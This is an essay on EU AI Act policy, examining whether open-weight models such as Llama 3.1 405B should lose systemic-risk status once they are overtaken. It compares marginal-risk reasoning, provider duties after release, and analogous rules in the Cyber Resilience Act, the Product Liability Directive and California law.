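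Although the release of a model's weights can't be reversed, the Commission could designate the model again if it ended the model's systemic-risk status by mistake. The provider might have stopped testing the model and reporting incidents in the meantime, which could deprive the Commission of useful information. But copies of the model would have been in circulation with or without the status. The irreversibility of release is therefore a strong reason to be careful before publishing weights, but a weaker reason to refuse ever to end the status.

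### Objections to a permanent status

Permanent status would be hard to reconcile with the current AI Act. The Act lets providers of designated models ask for reassessment, with no exception for models whose weights are public. The lack of an exception was probably deliberate, because other parts of the same chapter deal specifically with open-source models. US law on systemically important financial companies is more favourable to the designated company. The Financial Stability Oversight Council must review each designation at least once a year, and must lift it if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, find that the company no longer meets the standard.

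Supporters of a bar on exit can reply that closed models could still be reassessed, and that legislators could write an exception for open ones. The prospect of exit gives a company like GE Capital a reason to reduce its risks, but the provider of an open-weight model has few ways left to respond. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but it does not give the Commission the power to refuse all reassessment requests for open-weight models under current law.

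Another objection to blocking exit is that the number of supervised models would keep growing. Developers release new open-weight models every year, and none of those with systemic-risk status would ever lose it. The AI Office would have to divide its attention between the newest models and more and more old ones that hardly anyone used.

The usual remedy for an outdated list is to raise the compute threshold, but this would cause a problem for supporters of a bar on exit. If a higher threshold removed the presumption for old open-weight models, many of them could leave the list without anyone examining their risks, which is stranger than letting them leave one by one on good evidence. If the bar kept them on the list regardless, the list would keep growing.

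The best reply is that a growing list of models may reflect a growing danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each release seems acceptable on its own. A regulator that dismissed old models one at a time could miss the total. This is a reason to track all released models together, but it does not show that each provider should have the full set of duties forever. The AI Office could monitor old models without imposing those duties.

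A permanent status might also discourage companies from publishing weights. De Gregorio warns that a strict definition of open source would bring most open-weight models under the full systemic-risk duties and could stifle their release. He overstates the effect of the definition, because a model that fails to qualify as open-source normally takes on extra documentation duties, not the systemic-risk ones. But his concern makes more sense for models that have systemic-risk status, especially if they can never lose it.

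The losses could be considerable. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research needs direct access to a model's weights, that hospitals and other users with sensitive data may want to run a model on their own premises, and that local developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. These losses are hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to rely on research into open-source software and open science.

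Supporters of blocking exit may welcome some deterrence, since it would make companies think harder before releasing weights, which is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. Deterrence might also delay releases without preventing them. When Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, it first let selected security partners test it, then offered wider access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

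A bar on exit could encourage providers to delay public release for much longer. If it applied only to models whose weights were already public, a provider could keep its weights private, wait for the Commission to end the model's status, and then publish them. The public would get the model later, when it was less advanced relative to others and defenders had had more time to prepare, but researchers and small companies would always have to work with older models.

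### A bar or a heavier burden of proof

Most of the sound points in the argument support a heavier burden of proof for open-weight models rather than an absolute bar, under which the Commission would refuse every request concerning such a model without looking at the evidence. With a heavier burden, the Commission would consider the evidence but require more than it would for a closed model. The provider already has the burden of proof, so only the amount it had to prove would change.

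Tse and colleagues suggest that evaluators can judge a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with its filters and monitoring in place, but should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of it by fine-tuning. Ordinary tests, which give a model questions and check its answers, show only the minimum that such a group could achieve. To produce the extra evidence, the provider would therefore have to attack its own model and test the most capable altered versions that others had published.

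This kind of testing is practical. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. OpenAI did this to decide whether to publish the weights, but a provider could use the same method years later to support a request for exit.

Meta would have to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B for hacking, give it up-to-date tools and rerun the Cybench hacking exercises, rather than simply report the model's existing score of 8%, against 93% for the best model. If the score rose to 15%, the Commission would have good evidence that the model was still far behind, at least in this area. If it rose to 80%, the Commission would have good reason to refuse exit. A bar on exit for publicly released models would require the Commission to refuse in both cases.

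The Commission could also require open-weight models to be further behind the frontier than closed ones before they lose systemic-risk status. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise all its uses. They add that estimates of its remaining risk are less certain. A wider safety margin is a sensible response to that uncertainty, and a provider whose model is old enough could still meet it.

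The Commission could probably introduce much of this without new legislation. The criteria for designation already include a model's adaptability and its access to tools, so the Commission can ask for evidence about both when it reassesses an open-weight model. An absolute bar on exit would almost certainly require legislators to amend the Act. Even if the Commission used its power to add public weights to the criteria, they would be only one factor in an overall assessment.

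A heavier burden could still block exit in practice if the Commission required proof that nobody will ever find a way to make an old model dangerous, which no provider can give. The computer scientist David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. For exit to remain possible, the Commission would have to accept the best tests available at the time of the request, and designate the model again if someone later found a way to make it much more capable.

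## The view that a released model should leave once newer models overtake it

This section examines the view that an open-weight model should lose its systemic-risk status once it falls far behind newer models, even though its weights are unchanged, its provider has done nothing, and copies are still in circulation. Supporters can argue from the wording of the AI Act and from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

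### A frontier that moves

The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and it defines those capabilities by the level of the most advanced models. The legal argument is that a model that has clearly fallen behind therefore cannot present a systemic risk in the Act's sense. The European Commission accepts this inference in paragraph 34 of its Guidelines.

Under paragraph 38, a model can lose its high-impact capabilities even if the model itself stays the same, because the Commission expects the required level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Llama 3.1 405B could therefore have met the definition in July 2024 and fail it today. However, the paragraph belongs to the Commission's rules on rebuttals. It covers how the Commission will judge a model on the day of notification and does not give the provider another chance to rebut the classification later.

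A legal analysis, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), describes high-impact capabilities as "necessary but not sufficient" for the status. Supporters of exit need only the claim that these capabilities are necessary. The claim that they are not sufficient is more controversial, because the paper's example of a highly capable model without systemic risk is one with near-perfect guardrails, and the Commission refuses to count guardrails as a ground for exit.

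The legal argument is weakest for widely used models, because Recital 111 says a model can also present systemic risks through a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A bias in a very popular model can affect millions of people even if the model is far from the frontier. The Commission can designate such a model if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the leading group, though *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the Act does not define this equivalence. Being overtaken removes the usual ground for systemic-risk status, but a widely used model could still have the status because of its impact.

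Someone also has to decide when a model has fallen behind. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published in the Commission's Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggests combining models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks into a compact measure of general capability. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few underlying factors behind most of the differences between many scores. The Commission could then set a threshold on this measure.

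An old model might trail badly on a compact measure of overall capability but still be close to the best at one dangerous task, particularly if someone has fine-tuned it for that task. The Guidelines don't specify how far behind a model must be to lose its systemic-risk status, or whether it must be behind at everything.

### Rules for five to fifteen providers

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter said they wrote it "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties, because the Act's definition concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces their statement, which they issued when the Commission published the final Code in July 2025.

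The chairs thought the compute threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Besides a new threshold, they wanted a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption, and possibly thresholds based on capabilities. They also asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

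That last request would have nearly the same effect as letting overtaken models leave. If the duties cover only frontier risks, the provider of an overtaken model has little left to assess, even if the model stays on the Commission's list. However, the chairs did not discuss models that lose their lead after release or treat open-weight models separately. Their figure of 5 to 15 also counts providers rather than models. A company with one leading model and six old ones is one provider, so the figure is little help in deciding what should happen to the six. The chairs' statement is not part of the Code and does not bind the Commission.

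The chairs' figure does indicate the scale of supervision they designed the chapter for. A few large companies can afford the repeated testing and reporting it calls for. Applying it indefinitely to every model that was once near the frontier would require supervision on a larger scale.

### How to estimate marginal risk

Legislators could rewrite the definitions, so supporters also need a reason why old models should lose their systemic-risk status. They argue that an old model adds little danger if anyone who wants to misuse it can get a better one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness against those of closed models or other technologies.

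The standard framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They observe that a language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but that much of this information is already on the internet. An analyst who tests only the model will find a danger, while one who also checks the internet may find that the model has added little to it. The framework has six steps, which the authors apply to the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

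1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. In this example, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for flaws they can exploit.
2. **Assess the existing risk without open-weight models.** Attackers already have automated tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. They also have a natural advantage, since they need only one usable flaw and defenders have to deal with all of them.
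3. **Assess the existing defences.** Companies scan their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model.
5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.** Defenders can use the same models. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzer test more of a program's code.
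6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Models have since become far better at hacking, so that conclusion can't be assumed to hold for current models. But the steps still work, and the sixth shows which assumptions to check again.

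Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework to assess what changes when a company publishes a model's weights, not to decide whether a model should lose its systemic-risk status. A company seeking to end that status published the weights long ago, so an analyst would have to ask instead how much the danger would fall if every copy of the old model disappeared.

Suppose a criminal gang uses Llama 3.1 405B to look for software flaws. If the model vanished, the gang could download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is newer and has less than a third as many weights to store and run. The gang might lose a few days adapting its tools. On this reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B now adds almost nothing to the threat.

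Tse and colleagues reach a similar position on new releases. They would reserve the most intensive testing and monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and require standardised tests for those that match it. For models well below the frontier, they recommend lighter measures such as simplified evaluations and industry self-governance. If a new model deserves light treatment, an old one at the same level probably should not have the full set of duties.

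The reasoning for low marginal risk is stronger than the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of different misuses and found that six had not completed all the steps for assessing marginal risk. Those six studies were insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that this does not make them wrong. The gaps don't show that the added risk was low either. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A provider that wants its model to lose systemic-risk status would therefore have to do much of the research itself.

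### How small additions accumulate

A series of releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and together make the world much more dangerous. Suppose an unskilled attacker succeeds at a certain kind of attack 10% of the time, and regulators accept any new model that raises this rate by no more than two percentage points. After 20 releases that each raise it by the full two points, the attacker succeeds half the time. No release broke the rule, because regulators compared each model with a world that already contained all the earlier ones.

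The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this criticism in general terms. It also describes estimates of a model's effect after release as complex and dependent on context. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter for a single release but would matter if it were repeated 20 times.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote before that report, but their framework allows a reply to it. They say that analysts can use baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. Regulators could therefore choose a fixed date and compare every later release with the world as it was then. In the example, the twentieth model would bring the total increase to 40 points, and regulators could refuse it. The framework's fifth step also requires analysts to anticipate new defences, which might lower the attacker's success rate between releases. Tse and colleagues, who accept the criticism, want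 developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

However, a fixed baseline would undermine the case for exit. Compared with the world just before its release, Llama 3.1 405B makes at least as much possible today as it did in July 2024. It looks harmless only when compared with later models. Supporters of exit therefore need a moving baseline, but a moving baseline lets small additions go unnoticed. The Act has a moving baseline, since paragraph 38 rules out a fixed level of capability, so a model can lose its systemic-risk status without anyone having shown that its capabilities are safe.

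This is a more serious problem for decisions about release than for decisions about exit, because a new release can raise the attacker's success rate, while removing an old model from a list adds no capability. In the example, the attacker would use the twentieth model, and its provider would still have the duties if that model was among the most advanced.

But marginal risk would be a bad legal test on its own. If two companies published equally capable models in the same week, each could argue that its model added no risk because attackers could use the other. Both would escape supervision, although together they had created the danger. The Act avoids this result because a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, however many others also do. Marginal risk can explain why an overtaken model should lose its systemic-risk status, but the Commission should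 still require the model to have fallen behind newer ones.

### Overtaken by which models?

The argument so far depends on attackers being able to switch to the newer models, which they may not be able to do if those models are closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. An open-weight model can therefore trail several closed models and still be the strongest that anyone can run without account checks, filters or monitoring.

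In their other worked example, Kapoor and colleagues examined the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and found a considerable marginal risk. People had fine-tuned open-weight models to depict particular individuals, and these models were much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop. Many could run on a laptop or phone. The developer of a closed image generator can block such requests, so a better closed generator does not replace an old open one for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing models already released even if future ones had robust safeguards.

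Finding software flaws is different because security staff and criminals may ask a model for the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the provider of a closed model can reliably tell the two groups apart. A criminal might then use the closed model without being noticed, which makes it a real substitute for an open one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models, whose safeguards also fail, are intrinsically safer.

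The best comparison therefore depends on the threat. The Commission should count a closed model as an alternative to the extent that its safeguards would fail to stop the attacker. Only other open-weight models are relevant when closed providers can recognise and block the misuse, but when it looks like ordinary work, the comparison should include the strongest open and closed models.

The framework leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier policy brief, which shares several authors with the framework, named closed models and pre-existing technologies as the two baselines. The later paper also allows "other relevant reference points", which could include rival open-weight models.

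When OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, it compared maliciously fine-tuned versions of the model with closed models and with three open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than usual to the harm gpt-oss would add because it could do little to intervene after release. OpenAI did not fine-tune the three open-weight rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already get from open-weight models.

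On one of the tests, it made almost no difference whether a released model was compared with open or closed models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed about as well. A model that had fallen behind either group would therefore have fallen behind both. The choice of comparison becomes important when closed models pull ahead of open ones.

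The choice of which models to compare against could greatly affect when a model can leave. Suppose that the best open-weight models are 12 months behind the best closed ones, that both improve at a steady pace, and that the Commission requires a model to be 18 months behind before it can leave. A company then releases the strongest open-weight model. If the Commission compares it with all models, it is already 12 months behind on release and can leave six months later. If the Commission compares it only with other open-weight models, it has no gap on release and must wait the full 18 months. If the required gap were 12 months or less, the provider could rebut the presumption immediately under the first comparison.

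Newer models have overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, whether it is compared with closed models or with other open-weight models. The two comparisons would give different answers for an open-weight model that trails the leading closed models but that no other open-weight model surpasses. Regulators should worry most about a model like that losing its systemic-risk status.

### The comparison the Act requires

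The text supports comparing a released model with all other models. Article 3(64) refers to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" without qualification, and Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Recital 111 makes no distinction either. The legislators mentioned open-source models separately when they wanted different rules for them, so they probably did not mean for open-weight models to be compared only with each other here.

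The definition in Article 3(63) also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A stronger model inside a company's laboratory should therefore not count as having overtaken a released one. The newer model must be available in some form, even if only through a closely supervised API.

Under paragraph 38, the required level changes as "risks evolve" as well as capabilities. Someone who favours the narrower comparison could point to those words, and the Commission might use them to take account of what people can run without supervision. But they explain why the level changes over time, and it would be a stretch to read them as setting separate levels for downloadable models and other models.

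The European Commission could better keep the strongest open-weight model under supervision by designating it. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive under the criteria in Annex XIII. It would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading group. This would be difficult to argue on capabilities for a model a year behind the best, but easier on impact, especially if many European businesses had built products on the model because they could run it themselves.

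Designation would also give the provider a clearer way to have the status removed later. If the Commission based its decision partly on the lack of a stronger open-weight model, the release of one would be a new reason to request reassessment after six months. The Commission could then end the status once both attackers and ordinary users could download a better model.

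## The view that duties should depend on what the provider still controls

Under both the view that would block exit and the view that would allow it, a provider keeps or loses all its systemic-risk duties together. After publishing a model's weights, a provider can still test the model but cannot watch what people do with their copies. Keeping the status therefore leaves the provider with some duties it cannot perform, while ending it lets the provider drop duties it could easily have kept performing.

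A third view is that legislators should consider each duty separately. The provider would keep the duties it can still perform, the impossible ones would end, and others would pass to the companies that host, modify or deploy the model. The duties might be divided like this:

| Task | Who could do it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Retest the released version as new techniques appear | The provider |
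| Report serious incidents | The provider and deployers, for incidents they learn of |
| Publish warnings and corrected versions | The provider, though users can ignore them |
| Check who downloads the model | Hosting sites, for downloads from their own pages |
| Watch requests for signs of misuse | Companies that run the model for customers |
| Test an altered version | Whoever altered it |
| Withdraw every copy | Nobody |

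Meta could rerun hacking tests on Llama 3.1 405B every year, because the tests require only the weights. It has no way of knowing that a company in Lyon uses the model to answer customers' questions, but that company could report any serious incident that results.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) makes a general case for sharing duties in this way. It argues that one company should take the lead before a product reaches the market, so that companies do not repeat each other's checks. Once the product is on the market, harm may occur in ways nobody foresaw, and fixed roles encourage companies to blame each other. The paper would therefore make every company in the chain responsible for ensuring that the others have the information they need to deal with incidents.

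These recommendations would spread duties more widely, but the provider would still have its own. They come from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the project. Both companies host other developers' models, so they have an interest in how the law divides these duties, although the authors alone are responsible for the paper.

Meyers and colleagues also show how much currently depends on the status. Providers of models with systemic risk must monitor them and report serious incidents, while providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties once a model is on the market. If duties were divided according to what the provider still controls, losing the status would change much less.

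### Support periods for software

Manufacturers of routers, phones and computer programs have a milder version of the same problem, because their products end up in other people's homes and offices. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires them to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, which must reflect how long people will probably use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Manufacturers must show buyers the month and year it ends. They must also keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

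The duty to fix flaws can therefore end while many people still use the product. This supports the idea that an AI provider's duties need not last as long as the copies do. But the support period ends on a date fixed in advance, whether or not the product has become less dangerous. If a similar rule gave Llama 3.1 405B five years of support, Meta would have to keep testing it until July 2029, however far it fell behind newer models. A fixed date would, however, avoid disputes about whether the model was still near the frontier.

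Lighter duties can last longer. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours, and inform affected users. Article 14 sets no end date for these duties.

The Act also treats old products differently from new ones. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027 and apply to products sold before then only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Legislators could similarly require providers of old open-weight models to report what they learn without imposing the full set of duties on them.

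Software updates are a less helpful comparison. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to install security updates automatically by default where applicable, but downloaded weights normally have no way to update automatically. Someone with a faulty router also usually wants the repair, because the flaw puts them at risk, whereas someone who uses an AI model to attack other people has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

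The rule for modifiers is more promising. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A change that increases the risk can be substantial even if it took little work. Under a similar rule for AI, a person who removed a model's safeguards using little computing power and published the result could become responsible for that version. The AI Act's present test, based largely on computing, would usually not cover such a change.

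The Act also has a category for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free and open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development. The authorities cannot fine them for breaking the rules.

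Stewards have lighter duties because of their role in open-source development, not because they have lost control of the software, so the category is a poor fit for companies that publish weights. A company that makes money from its own free software is a manufacturer with the full duties. Meta's Llama licence also restricts what users may do, so Llama would probably not count as free and open-source software.

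### Liability and the meaning of control

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), governs who must pay when a defective product harms someone. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance (2024) notes that its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

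Courts must consider how safe a product was when it reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when that control ended. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the product lacked a safety update that was within its control to supply. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is also liable as a manufacturer.

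Under these rules, losing control limits a manufacturer's responsibility for later events but does not excuse defects that were there from the start. A company that published a model with a dangerous flaw could not escape liability by pointing out that it no longer controlled the copies.

Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it cannot make users install them. The provider of an open-weight model can nearly always publish a corrected version, so the directive, read literally, could treat the provider as being in control for many years after release.

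Control also covers modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Many open-weight licences allow users to modify the model, and courts will have to decide whether such general permission counts as authorisation or consent. If it does, a provider could be liable for some versions that other people made.

Any law that ended an AI provider's duties when the provider lost control of its model would therefore need to define loss of control more precisely. For open-weight models, the law could end the duty to withdraw the model but keep the duty to warn and correct.

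The Product Liability Directive cannot replace supervision. It entitles individuals to compensation for injuries, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not cover every harm that makes a model a systemic risk. It also will not apply to the version of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta released in 2024.

### California's two approaches

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of all copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Developers would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

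SB 1047 would still have held developers responsible for the decision to release a model. It would have barred them from making a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included unmodified copies and versions that others had fine-tuned with limited computing power, so developers would have had to consider before release what others might do with the weights.

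Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and contains no shutdown duty. Zhang describes it as requiring frontier developers to disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also issue a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

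SB 1047 included a duty that a developer can perform only on copies it controls, and limited the duty to those copies. SB 53 mostly imposes duties that a company can perform whether or not its weights are public. SB 53's approach is easier to apply, but it gives the state no power to stop a dangerous release. Neither bill's threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 405B.

### What recent proposals ask after release

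Most proposals for open-weight models put the main duties before release. Zhang, for instance, calls for developers to specify likely attackers, which would add no duties after release.

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe it has proved to be. Most models would remain available to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, its developer could restrict downloads to approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could use the model in a closed test environment without receiving the weights.

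The developer would have to keep paying for these arrangements and monitoring them. Its duties would continue because it had kept some control. Özcan and colleagues ask much less of a provider once the weights are fully public. They say their approach does not require companies to withdraw existing models.

Tse and colleagues go further and want developers to monitor a model's effects through whatever feedback is available, even when the model is safe enough for full release. For example, a developer could look for misuse of similar models on its own API, examine altered versions that people have posted publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. They also want the developer to retest the affected parts if it changes the model's training or gives the model new tools.

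They would leave identity checks and usage monitoring to hosting platforms and the companies that deploy the model. They also want those who modify models to have their own risk-management procedures. However, they consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone alters a released model for a harmful purpose.

These recommendations have no legal force. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to listing duties that a provider could still fulfill after release, but it does not set a duration for the monitoring. A support period like the one for software would provide one.

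### Release as a way out of regulation

If a company's duties end when it loses control of its model, it can escape them by giving up control. For example, a provider that would have to spend €5 million a year for four years on monitoring how customers use its model could save €20 million by publishing the weights and closing its own service. It would benefit financially from making the model harder to supervise. Özcan and colleagues warn against a similar result, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight models receive very little.

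One answer is to impose stricter duties before release. The provider would have to show that even the most dangerous version it could produce by fine-tuning was acceptable. How well this works depends on what happens if the model fails this test. If the provider only has to publish the results, it can post them alongside the weights and still escape the later duties. If failure prevents release, as SB 1047 would have required in cases of unreasonable risk, the provider can escape those duties only for models that pass.

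Such a rule would also encourage companies to build in protections that survive release. Tse and colleagues report that one of the most durable is removing hazardous material from the training data, since users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. But users can still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a database.

Duties before release cannot cover everything, because people may discover a way to make a model more dangerous years after it has passed its tests. A new rule would also come too late for models that are already public, and it might not remove the financial incentive. In the example, €3 million of extra testing would still leave the provider €17 million better off, before counting the income it lost by closing its service.

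Legislators could deal with this by replacing duties that release makes impossible. A provider that could no longer monitor its customers would have to search online for dangerous modified versions of its model and test them. A provider that could not withdraw its model would have to publish warnings and, where possible, a safer version. These duties should last for a fixed period, so that the provider could not end them by claiming to have lost control. A company whose weights were stolen would have a better case for relief, because it did not choose to give up control.

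A system that based duties only on what the provider still controls would reward companies for making their models impossible to supervise. A test that can prevent release, together with substitute duties after release, would answer most of this objection.

### What hosts and deployers cannot see

Hosts cannot take over all the supervision that a provider gives up. Meyers and colleagues note that Google's Model Garden offers more than 130 models and Microsoft's Azure catalogue more than 1,700. Both companies also supply the computers customers can use to run them. Hugging Face offers a much larger collection, but Meyers and colleagues distinguish it from these cloud platforms because it does not provide the same computing infrastructure. The operator of a site that only stores weights may be able to monitor downloads but not what happens afterwards.

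The AI Act barely provides for platforms that host AI models, and Meyers and colleagues argue that it would be strange to regulate a simple repository like a commercial service. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction, since hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. Legislators would probably have to create new duties for AI hosts, and could reasonably demand more from companies that also run the models.

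Hosts can be useful even if they see only part of how a model is used. Meyers and colleagues suggest that hosts could pass on information about serious incidents, vulnerabilities and updates. Hosts can also see some of the most important changes to a model. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users do not need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. If the team uses a public hosting site, the host can find that version without knowing who later runs it. But Tse and colleagues also warn that altered versions often appear on these sites without the original restrictions on use, so hosts could not rely on uploaders' labels.

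Hosts' knowledge is limited, so a provider should not lose a duty merely because a host can perform some of it. Meta might have to keep searching for dangerous versions of Llama 3.1 405B even if Hugging Face also had to check the versions on its own site. Some work would overlap, but that is better than each company assuming the other had done it.

Nobody in the chain can supervise a person who runs a private copy at home. Criminal law still applies to that person, but the police may learn of a crime committed with the model only after the harm has occurred. Keeping or ending the model's systemic-risk status would not change that. Dividing the duties can preserve the supervision that is still possible after release, but legislators should not assume that someone else can always replace the control the provider has given up.

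## What the status and its end change after release

Current law does not divide the duties in this way, so losing the status ends all of them at once. How much that matters depends on what the duties still achieve once the weights are public.

Article 55 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended in July 2026, sets four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, supplying or using the model. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attackers.

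The Code's Safety and Security chapter expands these duties into ten commitments. Providers that do not sign the Code must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. The table sorts the main commitments by how they change when the weights become public.

| Duty | Place in the Code | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|
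| Evaluate the model | Measure 3.2 | Still workable |
| Update the report to the AI Office | Measure 7.6 | Still workable |
| Make named people responsible for risk | Commitment 8 | Still workable |
| Keep records | Measures 9.4 and 10.1 | Still workable |
| Reduce the model's risks | Commitment 5 | Weakened |
| Monitor the model on the market | Measure 3.5 | Weakened |
| Report serious incidents | Measures 9.1 to 9.3 | Weakened |
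| Withdraw or recall the model if its risks are unacceptable | Measure 4.2 | Ended for copies already downloaded |
| Protect the weights from theft | Commitment 6 | Ended |

### Testing the model and reducing its risks

Release affects evaluation less than the provider's other duties because evaluation requires only the weights, which the provider still has. Under the Code, signatories must test a model at least as thoroughly as the people likely to misuse it could, which may mean fine-tuning it and giving it tools. They need not repeat tests whose results still hold, but the Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for a new test, for most risks and methods.

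Public weights make one part of this easier. Signatories to the Code must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they can do so by publishing the weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both with and without post-training, so outside evaluators already have much of what they would need.

Reducing the risks is harder. Safeguards must be robust enough to withstand fine-tuning and cleverly worded requests, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This requirement matters mostly before release, because a provider that knows users will be able to remove the model's refusals cannot count on them when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

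The Code's examples of safeguards differ in how well they work once people have downloaded the model. The provider can still filter requests on its own service, but not on copies that others run. It can no longer open access in stages, because the weights are already public. It can still offer companies safety tools such as Llama Guard, but these have no effect on users who don't want them.

Filtering the training data has a more lasting effect, though the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that removing material from whole scientific fields has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. Filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, has not given lasting protection, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. A provider can use this method only for its next model or for a retrained version of the old one.

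If a signatory decides that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Commission can also order a recall. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power publicly in September 2026, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). For an open-weight model, such measures can affect only people who have not yet downloaded it.

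### Monitoring until "retirement"

The Code gives eleven examples of how to monitor a model after it reaches the market, and most work for downloaded copies. The provider can collect feedback, reward people who find flaws, follow public leaderboards, and search software repositories, known malware and social media for signs of how people use the model. But the provider can log requests and answers only on its own service.

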